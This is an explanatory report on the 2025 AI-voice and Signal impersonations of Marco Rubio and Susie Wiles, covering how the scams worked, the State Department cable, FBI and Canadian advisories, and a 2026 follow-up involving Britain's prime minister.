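# The 2025 AI Voice Impersonations of Marco Rubio and Susie Wiles

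## Background: the officials, Signal and voice cloning

In the spring of 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Donald Trump's chief of staff, texted and called senators, governors and business executives. In mid-June, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the messaging app Signal and used it to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The State Department told its staff that the Rubio impersonator had used artificial intelligence, and some of the people the Wiles impersonator called heard a voice that sounded like hers. The Wall Street Journal broke the Wiles story on May 29, and the Washington Post broke the Rubio story in July.

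Weeks before he was impersonated, Rubio took on a second post that made his name more useful to an impostor. On May 1, Trump named him acting national security adviser and kept him on as secretary of state, according to MPR News' *Trump names Secretary of State Rubio as acting national security adviser* (2025). The secretary of state is the counterpart of every foreign minister, and the national security adviser coordinates defence, intelligence and diplomacy for the president. Nobody had held both jobs at once since Henry Kissinger in the 1970s, according to *All eyes are on Rubio as he navigates the world* (Ordoñez, 2026). *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Trump made the second appointment permanent in September 2026. Because Rubio held both posts, a foreign minister could expect to hear from him on almost any subject and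 would be unlikely to ignore him.

Wiles ran no department, but she was useful to an impostor because she controlled much of the access to Trump. *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers* (Collins and Treene) describes her as one of his closest advisers, often in touch with lawmakers who need to reach him, and says she has a long list of influential Republican contacts. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on computer crime, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Wiles had told associates someone had hacked the contacts on her cellphone. If she was right, her phone supplied the impostor with private numbers to call.

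### Signal and the display name

Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026), a post on Signal's blog, compares this to a locked mailbox with a slot. When a user registers, the app generates two linked keys. The public key is like the mailbox's address, and anyone who has it can drop a letter in. The private key opens the mailbox and stays on the user's device. Signal keeps a directory of public keys so that senders can look them up, but it has no copy of the private keys and therefore cannot read the messages.

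All of this protects the contents of a message but does not establish who wrote it. In August 2026 Signal introduced an automatic check that a phone number or username goes with the right public key, which guards against someone swapping the key in the directory. Even with this check, Yen writes, users do not know who controls the number or username. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, a help page, also states that the feature "does not prevent impersonation".

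The name at the top of a chat is even weaker evidence. A new user needs a phone number to sign up but can type any display name, which Signal calls a profile name. Signal's *Edit my Profile* gives almost no rules for it. The name can be a nickname, a single character or an emoji, and any number of people can use the same one. The app encrypts the profile along with everything else, so Signal does not know what names people choose, and nobody there could have noticed that a new user had chosen "Marco.Rubio@state.gov".

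That string works because it looks like an email address. The State Department decides who gets an address ending in state.gov, so an email that really comes from one carries some evidence of its origin, whereas the same characters typed into a name field do not. Hudson and Natanson reported in the Washington Post article *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign* that the string was not Rubio's actual address.

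If recipients have saved the sender's number in their phone's address book, Signal shows the name they saved. Otherwise, it shows the name the sender picked, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's guide to the app, and by default hides the sender's number, according to Signal's guide to phone number privacy. A foreign minister who had not saved the account's number would therefore most likely have seen a request from "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", without a number, and a choice to accept, delete or block it. The sender needed only the minister's number to reach him, because by default anyone who knows a number can type it into the app and send its owner a request.

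Signal users can check a contact's identity by comparing the chat's safety number, a code that both parties to a one-to-one chat can view. Signal suggests doing this by email, in person or over some other channel, so an impostor would also have to control the real person's other accounts. But this is a fair amount of effort for a short message from a busy official. Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* describes a "Name not verified" warning that Signal added in May 2026, after a wave of attacks on its users. The people whom the Rubio impostor contacted a year earlier did not have that warning.

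### The Yemen group chat

A display name on Signal is convincing only if the person it names might plausibly use the app. An accident in March 2025 had made it widely known by June that senior US officials did.

NPR's *The inside story of how a journalist was sent White House war plans* (2025) reports that on March 11 Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic, received a connection request from a Signal user identified as Michael Waltz, then national security adviser. Goldberg accepted, and two days later he was added to a group called "Houthi PC small group", where top officials were discussing plans to bomb the Houthis, an Iranian-backed rebel movement in Yemen. The DoD Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, later examined the episode and counted nineteen members, including Goldberg. About two hours before the strikes of March 15, Defense Secretary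 Pete Hegseth posted the aircraft's launch times and when the first bombs would fall. The Atlantic published its story on March 24 and the operational details two days later.

Rubio and Wiles, whom impostors would soon imitate, both belonged to that group. NPR lists Wiles among the participants, and the transcript reprinted by the inspector general includes a message under Rubio's name congratulating Hegseth and his team. Five defence officials told the inspector general's staff about other Signal groups in which Hegseth allegedly took part, although department rules bar such apps for official business with few exceptions.

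The scandal contributed to Waltz losing his job, which Rubio then took over. Hudson and Natanson report that it also reduced the use of Signal for group meetings on national security, though individual officials in the United States and elsewhere kept using the app for work and private messages. In NPR's *An AI imposter is pretending to be Marco Rubio*, an interview from July 2025, Hudson called Signal "a known conduit" for the administration and agreed that this made a message from a supposed Rubio more plausible. This is a sensible judgement from a well-informed reporter, but it does not show what any of the five recipients thought.

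Goldberg told NPR that he had at first assumed a hoax, perhaps by a foreign intelligence service. The account was genuine, but he doubted it because it seemed absurd that the national security adviser would approach him that way. After his story appeared, such an approach no longer seemed absurd, so a later impostor had one less doubt to overcome.

Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that the Rubio affair was "precisely why you shouldn't use Signal or other insecure channels" for government business. Nothing in the Rubio case suggests that anyone broke Signal's encryption, but no employer vouches for each account on the app. Government-issued phones typically come with stronger tools for confirming identity and run on private networks, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*.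 A foreign minister's phone is outside any such American network, so stricter use of official channels in Washington would have removed only part of the risk.

### How voice cloning works

A voice clone is synthetic speech that software makes to sound like a particular person, based on a recording of that person. Older speech software needed hours of studio recordings of one speaker. Current systems need far less because developers first train a model on recordings of many people. From these, the model learns how written words map to sounds, where a sentence rises and falls, and how voices differ. A short recording of the target then supplies the features particular to that person, such as pitch, accent, timbre and some of the pace. The software either condenses these features into a set of numbers or uses the recording itself as a pattern to continue. The impostor types a text, and the model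 converts it to speech in the target's voice.

Farid said cloning a voice requires 15 to 20 seconds of audio, "which is easy in Marco Rubio's case". Rubio has given speeches and interviews for decades. Wiles works mostly behind the scenes and has left fewer recordings, but 20 seconds is not much to find. The figure is a rule of thumb Farid gave to a newspaper, not a measured threshold, and a noisy sample will produce a worse copy than a clean one. Farid also does not think the operation requires a sophisticated actor. He said cloning services ask users to declare that they have permission to use the voice, and a dishonest user can simply say yes. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, whose company Pindrop sells protection against voice fraud and so stands to benefit from alarm about it, told Axios that hundreds of cloning tools exist and that each is getting easier to use.

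Farid thinks the harder part is getting the phone numbers linked to officials' Signal accounts. Once someone has those, he said, the impersonation is easy. If he is right, a contact list like Wiles's is more useful to an impostor than voice-cloning software.

Farid also explained why voicemail suited the Rubio impostor: "it's not interactive". In a live conversation, the other person can interrupt or ask about last week's meeting, and the impostor has to answer at once, in the right voice and with knowledge that the real official would have. Software that alters a speaker's voice as he talks can help with the sound of the answer but not with its substance. With a voicemail, the impostor can write the words in advance, generate the recording again until it sounds right, and send it to someone who cannot question it. The fake robocalls that used President Joe Biden's voice to discourage voting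 in the 2024 New Hampshire primary, which Axios cites as a precedent, were also one-way. A voicemail like this only has to get the recipient to write back, after which the impostor can continue by text.

### Smishing, vishing and account takeover

Security specialists classify both cases as phishing, which Signal's advice to users defines as a scam in which attackers impersonate trusted contacts or services to steal information. Smishing, from SMS and phishing, is phishing by text message to obtain information, money or access to accounts. Vishing, from voice and phishing, is the same deception by phone call or voice message. The attacker may use a voice clone, but a good mimic or a confident stranger can do it without one.

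The real aim of an impersonation is often account takeover, which means gaining control of someone's account, for example by getting them to hand over a login code. Signal calls the verification code that arrives during registration "the key to your account". Help Net Security describes a second method from the attacks on Signal users that came to light in 2026. The attacker persuades the victim to approve an extra device, which then receives the victim's messages as they come in.

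A takeover is more dangerous than a lookalike account because whoever controls the real account can write to the victim's friends in their existing chats, under the name they have saved. Yen concedes that Signal's key check alone would not expose the intruder. The false Rubio used a new account with a misleading name, but the department suspected that he was after "information or accounts", and capturing a foreign minister's account would have put him in a far better position for his next approach. The messages in the Wiles case did not come from her number either, according to the Associated Press story that SecurityWeek carried, so whoever got hold of her contacts does not seem to have been writing from her phone.

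### The evidence

There are four kinds of evidence on the two cases, each with a different weakness. Most of what the public knows about the Wiles impersonation comes from press reports based on unnamed sources, so readers cannot judge how close those sources were to the events. For the Rubio impersonation, there is also a State Department cable sent to all US diplomatic and consular posts on July 3, 2025. The Post obtained the cable, and CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes it at some length. The department sent it to warn colleagues while the inquiry was still open, so it records what the department believed that week. The FBI has published warnings about impostors who pose as senior officials, but these describe a campaign in general terms and do not identify the officials or the targets. Finally, researchers have tested how well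 people recognise cloned voices, but their volunteers listened to clips prepared for a study, and no published experiment has used the voicemails left by the Rubio impostor.

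## Press accounts and the leaked cable: what is known of the two impersonations

### The false Wiles

The Wall Street Journal's report of May 29, 2025 is still the main source on the Wiles impersonation, and other outlets mostly repeat it. By then the texts and calls had been going out for several weeks, and some recipients at first took the texts for official White House requests. According to Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*, a point-by-point summary of the Journal's story, the impostor asked one legislator for a list of people Trump might pardon. A chief of staff might plausibly want such a list, but would be less likely to request a cash transfer, as the impostor did in another case.

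The request for money and several smaller mistakes aroused suspicion. The impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. The Journal's sources, in a passage quoted by Krebs on Security, also described broken grammar and a tone more formal than hers. Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff*, a post on a conservative blog, cites the Journal for another clue, that some messages were sent while Wiles was travelling to the Middle East with Trump. CBS News's own sources said the unknown number made people wary, according to Newser's *Someone Has Been Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff* (2025). BBC's *FBI to probe effort to impersonate top Trump adviser, sources tell CBS* adds that some recipients grew suspicious when the impostor asked to continue the conversation elsewhere.

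People became suspicious because of the phone number, the wording and the requests, not the voice. The broken grammar is a little odd in a case known as an AI impersonation, since chatbots already wrote fluent English in 2025. The impostor probably typed at least some of the texts without AI, even if AI produced the voice.

A senior White House official told Collins and Treene of CNN that many of the people contacted doubted they were dealing with Wiles, and that some executives, senators and governors asked the White House, which is how it found out about the impersonation. Legal Insurrection, summarising the Journal, writes that people who believed the impostor interacted with the supposed Wiles account before she sent out a warning. The press accounts do not establish how many people did so or what they gave away.

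Other news organisations independently confirmed parts of the story. A White House official confirmed the investigation to the Associated Press, whose story Newsday carried. An official confirmed to CNN that the targets included chief executives, governors and members of Congress, and sources told CBS that the impostor had used Wiles's contacts file. The details about the pardon list, the cash transfer, the grammar and the familiar voice appear to come only from the Journal's unnamed sources.

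### The voice and the phone

People who heard a voice like Wiles's on the phone could describe how it sounded, but they could not know what had produced it. The Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that government officials believed the impostor had used artificial intelligence to imitate her. None of the accounts mentions a recording or a technical test behind this belief. A good human mimic would have left the same impression, although by 2025 voice-cloning software was much easier to find than such a mimic.

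The evidence that someone hacked her phone is also indirect. CNN's official said Wiles believed it had been hacked because the impostor had approached only high-profile people on her contact list. This makes it likely that the impostor had a copy of the list, but it does not show where the copy came from. Many phones synchronise their address books with a cloud account or a computer, and a thief could have taken the list from one of those without accessing the phone. The Associated Press wrote that it was unclear how anyone had gained access.

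The claim that someone breached Wiles's phone became firmer as people repeated it. CNN quoted Trump as saying "I've heard that they breached her phones or they tried to impersonate her", which was hearsay and gave a breach as only one of two possibilities. In the AP's version of his remarks, this became "They breached the phone; they tried to impersonate her." By July, Hudson and Natanson were reporting in the Washington Post, citing the Journal, that someone had breached the phone. Legal Insurrection went further, writing that the culprit had used Wiles's personal phone, even though it quotes a Journal passage saying the messages came from a different number. The Journal made a narrower claim, according to The Standard's *US probes effort to impersonate White House Chief of Staff WSJ reports*, that the incident affected her personal phone and not her government one.

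How officials should respond depends on how the contact list got out. In mid-June, FBI agents briefed more than 140 Senate staff members on phone security, and on June 30 Senator Ron Wyden complained to the bureau that the advice was too basic. He wanted it to recommend defences such as Apple's Lockdown Mode, which switches off phone features that spyware often exploits. This is good advice for senators in general, but it would have helped in the Wiles case only if someone had taken the contacts by planting spyware on her phone, which nobody has shown.

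### The inquiry and the responses to it

According to some of the Journal's sources, FBI officials told the White House that they did not believe a foreign nation was involved. A foreign government would have been an obvious suspect, since Iranian hackers had stolen documents from Trump's campaign the year before. The FBI's assessment dates from the early weeks of the inquiry. The public knows of it only secondhand and does not know the reasons for it.

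Krebs on Security said the impostor's methods suggested someone who was after money and "not particularly sophisticated". The cash request and the bad grammar fit that reading. The pardon list fits less well, because such a list could be valuable to a lobbyist, a journalist or a foreign government as well as a thief.

Trump made light of the affair, telling reporters on May 30 that Wiles was "an amazing woman" who could handle it and that "There's only one Susie." Kash Patel, the FBI director, said in a statement that the bureau treated threats to the president, his staff and the country's cybersecurity with "the utmost seriousness" and that protecting officials' communications was a top priority, but he gave no facts about the case. Tom Warrick, a former Department of Homeland Security official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Officials Say Wiles Impersonation Raises Red Flag*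 (2025), "This is a really serious problem," and called for an honest answer to the public.

As of early December 2026, the authorities do not appear to have announced an arrest, a charge or a named suspect in either the Wiles or the Rubio case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled the 2025 Wiles case in August 2026, after someone posing as Wiles had exchanged texts with the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and it still relied on the Journal's original report.

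### The cable on the false Rubio

The Rubio case is better documented because the State Department described it in writing. The Post, CBS, CNN, the AP and Reuters all quoted the July 3 cable, and their quotations agree, so there is little doubt about its wording. But all five relied on that one document, so their reports do not independently confirm the events.

According to the cable, the impostor opened the Signal account in mid-June and contacted "at least five non-Department individuals", so there may have been others besides the three foreign ministers, the governor and the member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The quoted passages do not show how the impostor approached the others, or whether the voicemails went to ministers or to Americans.

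The department thought the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate" these people with AI-generated text and voice messages to get "information or accounts". It hedged about the motive but was more definite that AI was used, though the published passages give no grounds for that. Investigators may have had better evidence here than in the Wiles case, because a voicemail leaves a recording that a specialist can examine. It is not publicly known whether any recipient handed over a recording.

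The cable said, "There is no direct cyber threat to the department from this campaign". KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, which carries a Reuters story, also quotes the rest of the sentence, which warned that if the impostor compromised one of the people contacted, information that others had shared with that person could leak. The department therefore saw a risk to what it had told foreign governments. Hansler's *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people* reports that the department suggested diplomats might want to warn their outside contacts. The department asked its staff to report any impersonation to the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, which was running the investigation, and told outsiders to report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

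The department said even less in public. At the July 8 briefing, a reporter asked spokeswoman Tammy Bruce whether the impostor had gained any access, and then whether she could tell Americans that there had been no damage. She declined to answer either way, according to Rev's transcript, *State Department Press Briefing for 7/08/25* (2025). She also would not say whether the State Department, another agency or an outside company had discovered the account. She told reporters, "When there is something to report, everyone here will hear it first."

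Rubio said more in Kuala Lumpur on July 10. Within days of his taking office in January, he said, foreign ministers were calling the State Department and "asking if I had just texted them". Psaledakis, in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*, took this to suggest earlier attempts at impersonation. If that is right, people were posing as Rubio about five months before the Signal account of June, and before the Yemen group chat made officials' use of the app public. The remark also shows that some ministers checked odd messages with the department. Rubio mentioned only texts, so his remark is not evidence of earlier voice clones.

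He said his impression was that the real targets were the people the impostor contacted, and that the aim was "to try to trick them into a call or whatever". He said he generally dealt with his counterparts through official channels to avoid such tricks. He expected more cases "because all you need is a recording of someone's voice".

### How sophisticated was it?

Some of the coverage was dramatic. The trade publication Biometric Update said the affair was possibly "one of the most audacious examples yet of AI-enabled political deception". The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI impersonation of US senator sparks national security concerns* (2025) says that the cable described "sophisticated manipulation", a phrase that does not appear in the passages the main news organisations quoted.

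The Associated Press report *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) cites two senior officials who did not have permission to speak publicly. One said the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The other said the department had still thought it "prudent" to warn its employees and foreign governments.

The two descriptions are partly about different things. Contacting three foreign ministers in the name of the secretary of state is audacious, but it takes only a phone number, a profile name and a short voice recording. The technical verdict from the AP's official is therefore easy to believe, and it matches what Hany Farid told the Post about how little skill such an operation requires. "Unsuccessful" is harder to assess, because it could mean that nobody believed the messages, that nobody replied, or only that nobody lost an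 account. The official worked for a government with an interest in playing the matter down, and Bruce would not rule out damage when a reporter asked her on the record. Hudson and Natanson wrote that it was unclear whether any recipients had responded. The attempt probably failed, but that conclusion rests on the word of one unnamed official.

### The Russia-linked Gmail campaign

The same cable described another, much more skilful operation. A hacker with links to Russia had been posing as a State Department official since April to get into the private Gmail accounts of think-tank scholars, Eastern European activists, journalists and former officials. According to Hansler, the activity matches what researchers at Google and at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates hacking, had published in June.

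Citizen Lab's *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) describes a patient impersonation. On May 22, "Claudie S. Weber" of the State Department invited Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, to a consultation. She wrote from a Gmail address but copied in four addresses ending in state.gov, one of them supposedly her own. The researchers found no sign that she exists. They think the attacker made up the official addresses, knowing that the department's mail server seems to accept messages to non-existent recipients without returning an error. Her colleagues appeared to be reading along, and Giles saw no reason for alarm.

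More than ten exchanges followed over several weeks. When Giles could not make the proposed date, the attacker did not press him and suggested registering for a secure departmental platform so that he could take part in future. Giles then followed instructions in a professional-looking PDF for creating an app-specific password, a code that lets an older mail program into a Google account without the usual second login step. He sent the attacker several of these passwords, which gave access to his email, because he believed they would admit him to the platform. Google later noticed and locked the accounts.

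The attacker told Giles to type "ms.state.gov" into the box for the password's name, which is only a label and accepts any text. The Rubio impersonator also tried to appear official by putting an official internet address in a field where it proved nothing. But this is an obvious trick for anyone posing as a State Department official, so it does not link the two operations.

The cable treated them as "two distinct campaigns", and CBS News described the Gmail operation as "separate and unrelated". The department attributed only the Gmail operation, writing that industry partners had traced it to an actor associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Google researchers Roncone and Shields (2025) were more cautious in *What's in an ASP?*. They judged the group likely to be sponsored by the Russian state but had only "low confidence" in its connection to APT29, the hacking group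 that US officials tie to the SVR. The group continued operating after this exposure. Google saw new attempts in late June 2025 and was still tracking the group in August 2026, according to Paganini (2026), in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*.

Neither the cable nor the officials who discussed it named a suspect in the Rubio case. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Rubio on July 14 that he had no information pointing to a foreign state and that hoaxers could also have carried out the impersonation. The rest of his letter dwells on his concern about Chinese deepfakes (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). The FBI's reported view in May that no foreign nation was involved was about the Wiles impersonation, so it does not settle whether one was involved in the Rubio case.

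### Errors in later accounts

Some of the mistakes that have spread through the coverage make the Rubio case look more serious than the evidence allows. Mishcon de Reya wrote that the impostor had created a fraudulent email address, but the impostor had only typed a display name. ASIS International's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice* notes that NBC News reported the display name "is not a functional email address". If it had been functional, the department would have had to ask how an outsider obtained a mailbox on its own system. The Post reported that, according to the cable, someone had impersonated other State Department personnel by email, which may have added to the confusion.

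The AP reported that the impostor had approached "a U.S. senator", a phrase Krishnamoorthi's letter quotes. In the passages that the Post and CBS quote, the cable uses "member of Congress", which could equally mean a representative. The AP had a copy of the cable and may have learned more from officials, but it attributed the detail to the cable, so "member of Congress" is the safer term.

Ticong (2025), in *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat*, wrote that some recipients of the Rubio messages initially believed them. Nothing in the quoted parts of the cable supports this, and it conflicts with the Post's statement that nobody knew whether the recipients had responded. Some people who received texts from the Wiles impersonator did say they first took them for official requests, so the claim may have come from that case.

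One person may have been behind both impersonations. The cable noted that the Rubio effort resembled a May incident, investigated by the FBI, in which someone posed as other senior officials. Hansler connected this with the Wiles inquiry. Both cases involved a famous name, a familiar-sounding voice, and an attempt to move the conversation to another channel. But the Journal reported the Wiles impersonation two weeks before the Rubio impersonator opened an account, so someone else could have read about it and copied the idea. The reported behaviour also differs, since no account of the Rubio case mentions a request for money. The similarities gave investigators good reason to compare the cases, but to establish a common culprit they would need something like a shared phone number, device or payment. They have not made any such link public.

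### What nobody has published

Neither the voicemails from the false Rubio nor any recording of the false Wiles has been made public. Officials would not discuss the contents of the Rubio messages with the Post. Krishnamoorthi asked Rubio to provide, by August 1, 2025, a description of the messages and anything known about the sender, but no description has become public. The public therefore cannot judge how good the imitation was or know whether the impostor asked the ministers for anything specific.

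The official who spoke to CNN also refused to identify anyone whom the false Wiles had contacted, and the cable did not name the three ministers, the governor or the member of Congress. Reporters therefore cannot ask these people whether they recognised the voice, replied, or had ever exchanged Signal messages with the real Rubio. The government has not released a forensic analysis in either case, so the public does not know which software the impostors used or how officials concluded that they had used any.

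## The FBI's warnings and the cases that followed

On May 15, 2025, the FBI published its first warning about impostors posing as senior officials, two weeks before the Journal reported on the Wiles impersonation and about a month before the Rubio impostor opened the Signal account. It published a second warning on December 19, five months after the Post reported on the Rubio impersonation. Neither warning names Rubio or Wiles.

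The first warning therefore cannot have been a response to the Rubio case. It may have been a response to the Wiles case, since the impersonator had been texting people for several weeks when the Journal's story appeared, but the FBI has not said so. The warning does not officially confirm the Wiles story, though it looks that way because reporters have often mentioned the two together, as the AP did in the story that Newsday carried.

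### What changed between May and December

In May the FBI described a campaign that had begun the month before. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dated the activity to "at least 2023" and described the method in much more detail.

| | May 15, 2025 | December 19, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | April 2025 | At least 2023 |
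| Whom the impostors imitated | Senior US officials | Senior state, White House and cabinet-level officials, and members of Congress |
| Whom they targeted | Many current or former senior federal and state officials, and their contacts | Individuals, including officials' relatives and personal acquaintances |
| Method | Text or AI voice message to build rapport, then a malicious link disguised as a move to another messaging platform | Text or AI voice message on a topic the target knows, a quick move to an encrypted app, then a request |
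| What they wanted | Access to personal accounts, which could lead to more targets, information or money | A login code, personal documents, money or an introduction |

In 2023 Joe Biden was president, Rubio was a senator and Wiles worked for Trump's election campaign. Some of the impostors were therefore at work before either official took the job that made the name useful to them. The FBI did not explain the new date. Investigators may have found older incidents that fitted the pattern or started to define the pattern more broadly. Both warnings refer to "malicious actors" in the plural, and the FBI did not claim that they all work together.

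The December warning describes a typical approach. The impostor usually starts with an ordinary text message on a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately asks to move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The FBI's sample message proposes a Signal call and includes a number for it. On the new app, the impostor keeps the conversation going, for example by asking about trade and security negotiations, and may raise the possibility of a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. The impostor then asks for something, such as a login code, a copy of a passport, a wire transfer to an overseas bank or an introduction to someone the target knows.

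Parts of the FBI's description match both 2025 cases. The Wiles impersonator asked one person for a cash transfer, and the Rubio impersonator texted someone an invitation to talk on Signal, as Reuters reported from the cable. But the description covers most of what anyone posing as an official might try, so the match is only weak evidence that the same people were behind these cases and the wider campaign.

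### How a login code exposes a contact list

In December, the FBI added that impostors had asked victims for a login code that "allows the actors to sync their device with the victim's contact list". The bureau did not name the services involved, but this kind of theft generally works the same way. The impostor enters the victim's phone number or email address on a service's login page, and the service sends the victim a one-time code to confirm that the account's owner is logging in. The impostor, still posing as the official, asks for the code, perhaps saying it will open a secure call. Once he enters it, the service accepts his device as the victim's and copies to it whatever the account keeps in sync, which on some services includes the address book.

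A senior official's address book contains private numbers that are hard to find elsewhere. It also shows who knows whom, so the impostor can work out whose name each new target is likely to trust. If one of those targets also gives up a code, the impostor gets another address book. The impostor can also get new contacts by asking a victim for an introduction, but this is slower.

This could explain the Wiles case. If someone tricked her, or an aide who had a copy of her contacts, into giving up a code, they could have taken the list without breaking into her phone. But nobody has shown that this happened.

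### Would the FBI's advice have exposed the false Rubio?

The two warnings give almost identical advice on spotting a fake. A foreign minister could have read the first one before a voicemail in a voice like Rubio's arrived on Signal in mid-June, from an account called "Marco.Rubio@state.gov".

The FBI tells people to research the number a message came from. Signal hides the number by default, so the minister would probably have had nothing to look up. Even a visible number might not have helped much. The FBI notes that senders of fraudulent texts typically use software to generate numbers that belong to no particular phone or subscriber.

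Next, he should check email addresses and spelling for slight changes. The false Rubio would mostly have passed this check, since "state.gov" is spelled correctly. Hudson and Natanson reported that the full address was not Rubio's real one, so an office with the real one on file could have spotted the difference. Citizen Lab noticed that the department's server seems to accept mail even for nonexistent mailboxes, so writing to the false address would have been a poor test, and the minister's office might have just waited for a reply.

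In December 2024 the FBI advised people to look for distorted hands, odd jewellery and wrong shadows. This advice does not apply to a voicemail, and it is out of date even for pictures. Hany Farid, who co-founded a company that authenticates digital media, criticised the warning in November 2025. "You can't look for hands or feet. None of that stuff works," he told NBC News, in an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted as *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025). Less than four weeks later, the FBI repeated the advice in its second warning about people impersonating officials.

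The minister could also have listened closely to the tone and choice of words, as the FBI advises, though the FBI admits in the same sentence that a clone and a real voice "can sound nearly identical". The voicemails are not public, so nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the false Rubio's phrasing would have given him away, as it did the false Wiles. Nor can outsiders apply the FBI's advice to consider whether a request is plausible, although a real secretary of state might send an invitation to talk.

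Calling the person on an independently found number would have exposed the impersonation. The FBI also advises people contacted by an acquaintance from a new number or platform to confirm it through a channel they have used with that person before. The minister's office could have called the State Department and asked whether Rubio had left a voicemail. By Rubio's account, ministers had been making such calls since January. This check works however good the voice clone is, because the impostor doesn't control who answers the department's phone. But someone there must be able to get an answer from Rubio himself, since his staff may not know about every message he sends.

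Other parts of the advice would have limited the damage if the minister had been fooled. If he had refused to share login codes or open links, he would probably have kept his account, though he might still have told the impostor something confidential. The FBI rightly lists the call-back first, but follows it with much weaker checks.

### Canada's advisory and Wyden's complaint

Canada issued its own warning on June 23, 2025, about a week after the Rubio impostor opened the Signal account and two weeks before the public heard of it. *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, describes impostors who posed as senior government figures and sent malicious links and urgent requests for money to business executives and senior public officials. Some of the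 callers used AI to copy the voices of the people they impersonated.

The Canadian list of precautions includes "do not trust display names", which fits the Rubio case better than anything in the FBI's list. There is no sign that the Canadians knew about the Rubio impersonation when they wrote it. They referred to the FBI's warning and said they had seen similar tactics in "a related or linked campaign", which could mean the same culprits or only the same methods. They did not identify the officials the impostors imitated or say how many Canadians had lost anything.

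A week later, Senator Wyden wrote to the FBI about different advice, which agents had given Senate staff in a June briefing on phone security. According to Krebs on Security, Wyden said the agents had mostly told people to avoid suspicious links and public wifi, turn off Bluetooth, update their software and restart their phones regularly. He called this "insufficient" against foreign spies, who can buy spyware that infects a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Besides Apple's Lockdown Mode, he wanted the FBI to recommend Google's equivalent, Advanced Protection Mode, along with ad blockers, switching off the identifiers that advertisers use to track phones, and opting out of commercial data brokers. He noted that the FBI had recommended all of these in earlier advisories but was not passing them on to the people most at risk. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer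 Science Institute in Berkeley, agreed that the two protection modes should be the default for members of Congress and their staff.

Wyden was right about spyware, but most of his list would not help a senator recognise someone impersonating Wiles. Data brokers may be the exception, since Farid thinks private phone numbers are the hardest thing for an impostor to get, and brokers are one place to look for them.

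The FBI does not appear to have replied publicly. Its December warning repeated the advice from May almost word for word and included none of Wyden's suggestions, although it dealt with false messages rather than phone security in general.

### The false Wiles and the British prime minister

Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister on July 20, 2026, exchanged messages with someone posing as Wiles before he grew suspicious and broke off contact. Politico reported this on August 17, citing four unnamed officials, according to AP's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026).

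Burnham confirmed the exchange the next day. He told broadcasters that very little information had been exchanged, that it was "of zero consequence" and that he had reported the contact, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists ‘zero consequence’ from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026). His confirmation makes the case better documented than those of 2025, whose targets the press has not named. But the messages are not public, and Burnham had an obvious interest in calling them harmless. He also said, "I did everything right," but he did not fully follow the FBI's advice, which is to verify a sender before responding.

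Burnham never spoke to the impostor by phone, so a cloned voice played no part. The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* describes two earlier hoaxes on British politicians. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, talked on the phone for 18 minutes with a man claiming to be the prime minister of Armenia. The caller did not have to imitate a voice Johnson knew well. In 2024 one of Johnson's successors, David Cameron, had a video call with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. New office-holders may be especially easy to approach this way, because they expect to hear from foreign counterparts whose manner they do not yet know.

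The British embassy in Washington raised the matter with the White House because it feared someone had hacked Wiles's phone again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK Prime Minister Burnham messaged someone posing as top Donald Trump aide*. NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator* quotes a White House official as saying the incident "had nothing to do with the Chief of Staff's devices being hacked".

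The denial does not explain how the impostor got Burnham's number. The list of Wiles's contacts from 2025 is an unlikely source, since Burnham was not a member of parliament then. On the day of the Politico story, the Guardian reported that the personal numbers of at least three of Burnham's ministers had appeared online, though no one has connected that leak to the Wiles impersonation. Ronald (2026) writes in the CNN report *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone* that phishing attempts involving people associated with Wiles had continued in recent months.

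Trump suggested that Burnham had had "a miscommunication". James MacCleary, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to investigate. He wrote that Burnham's side had apparently not followed "routine measures" for guarding against such breaches.

### Cloned candidates and the complaint figures

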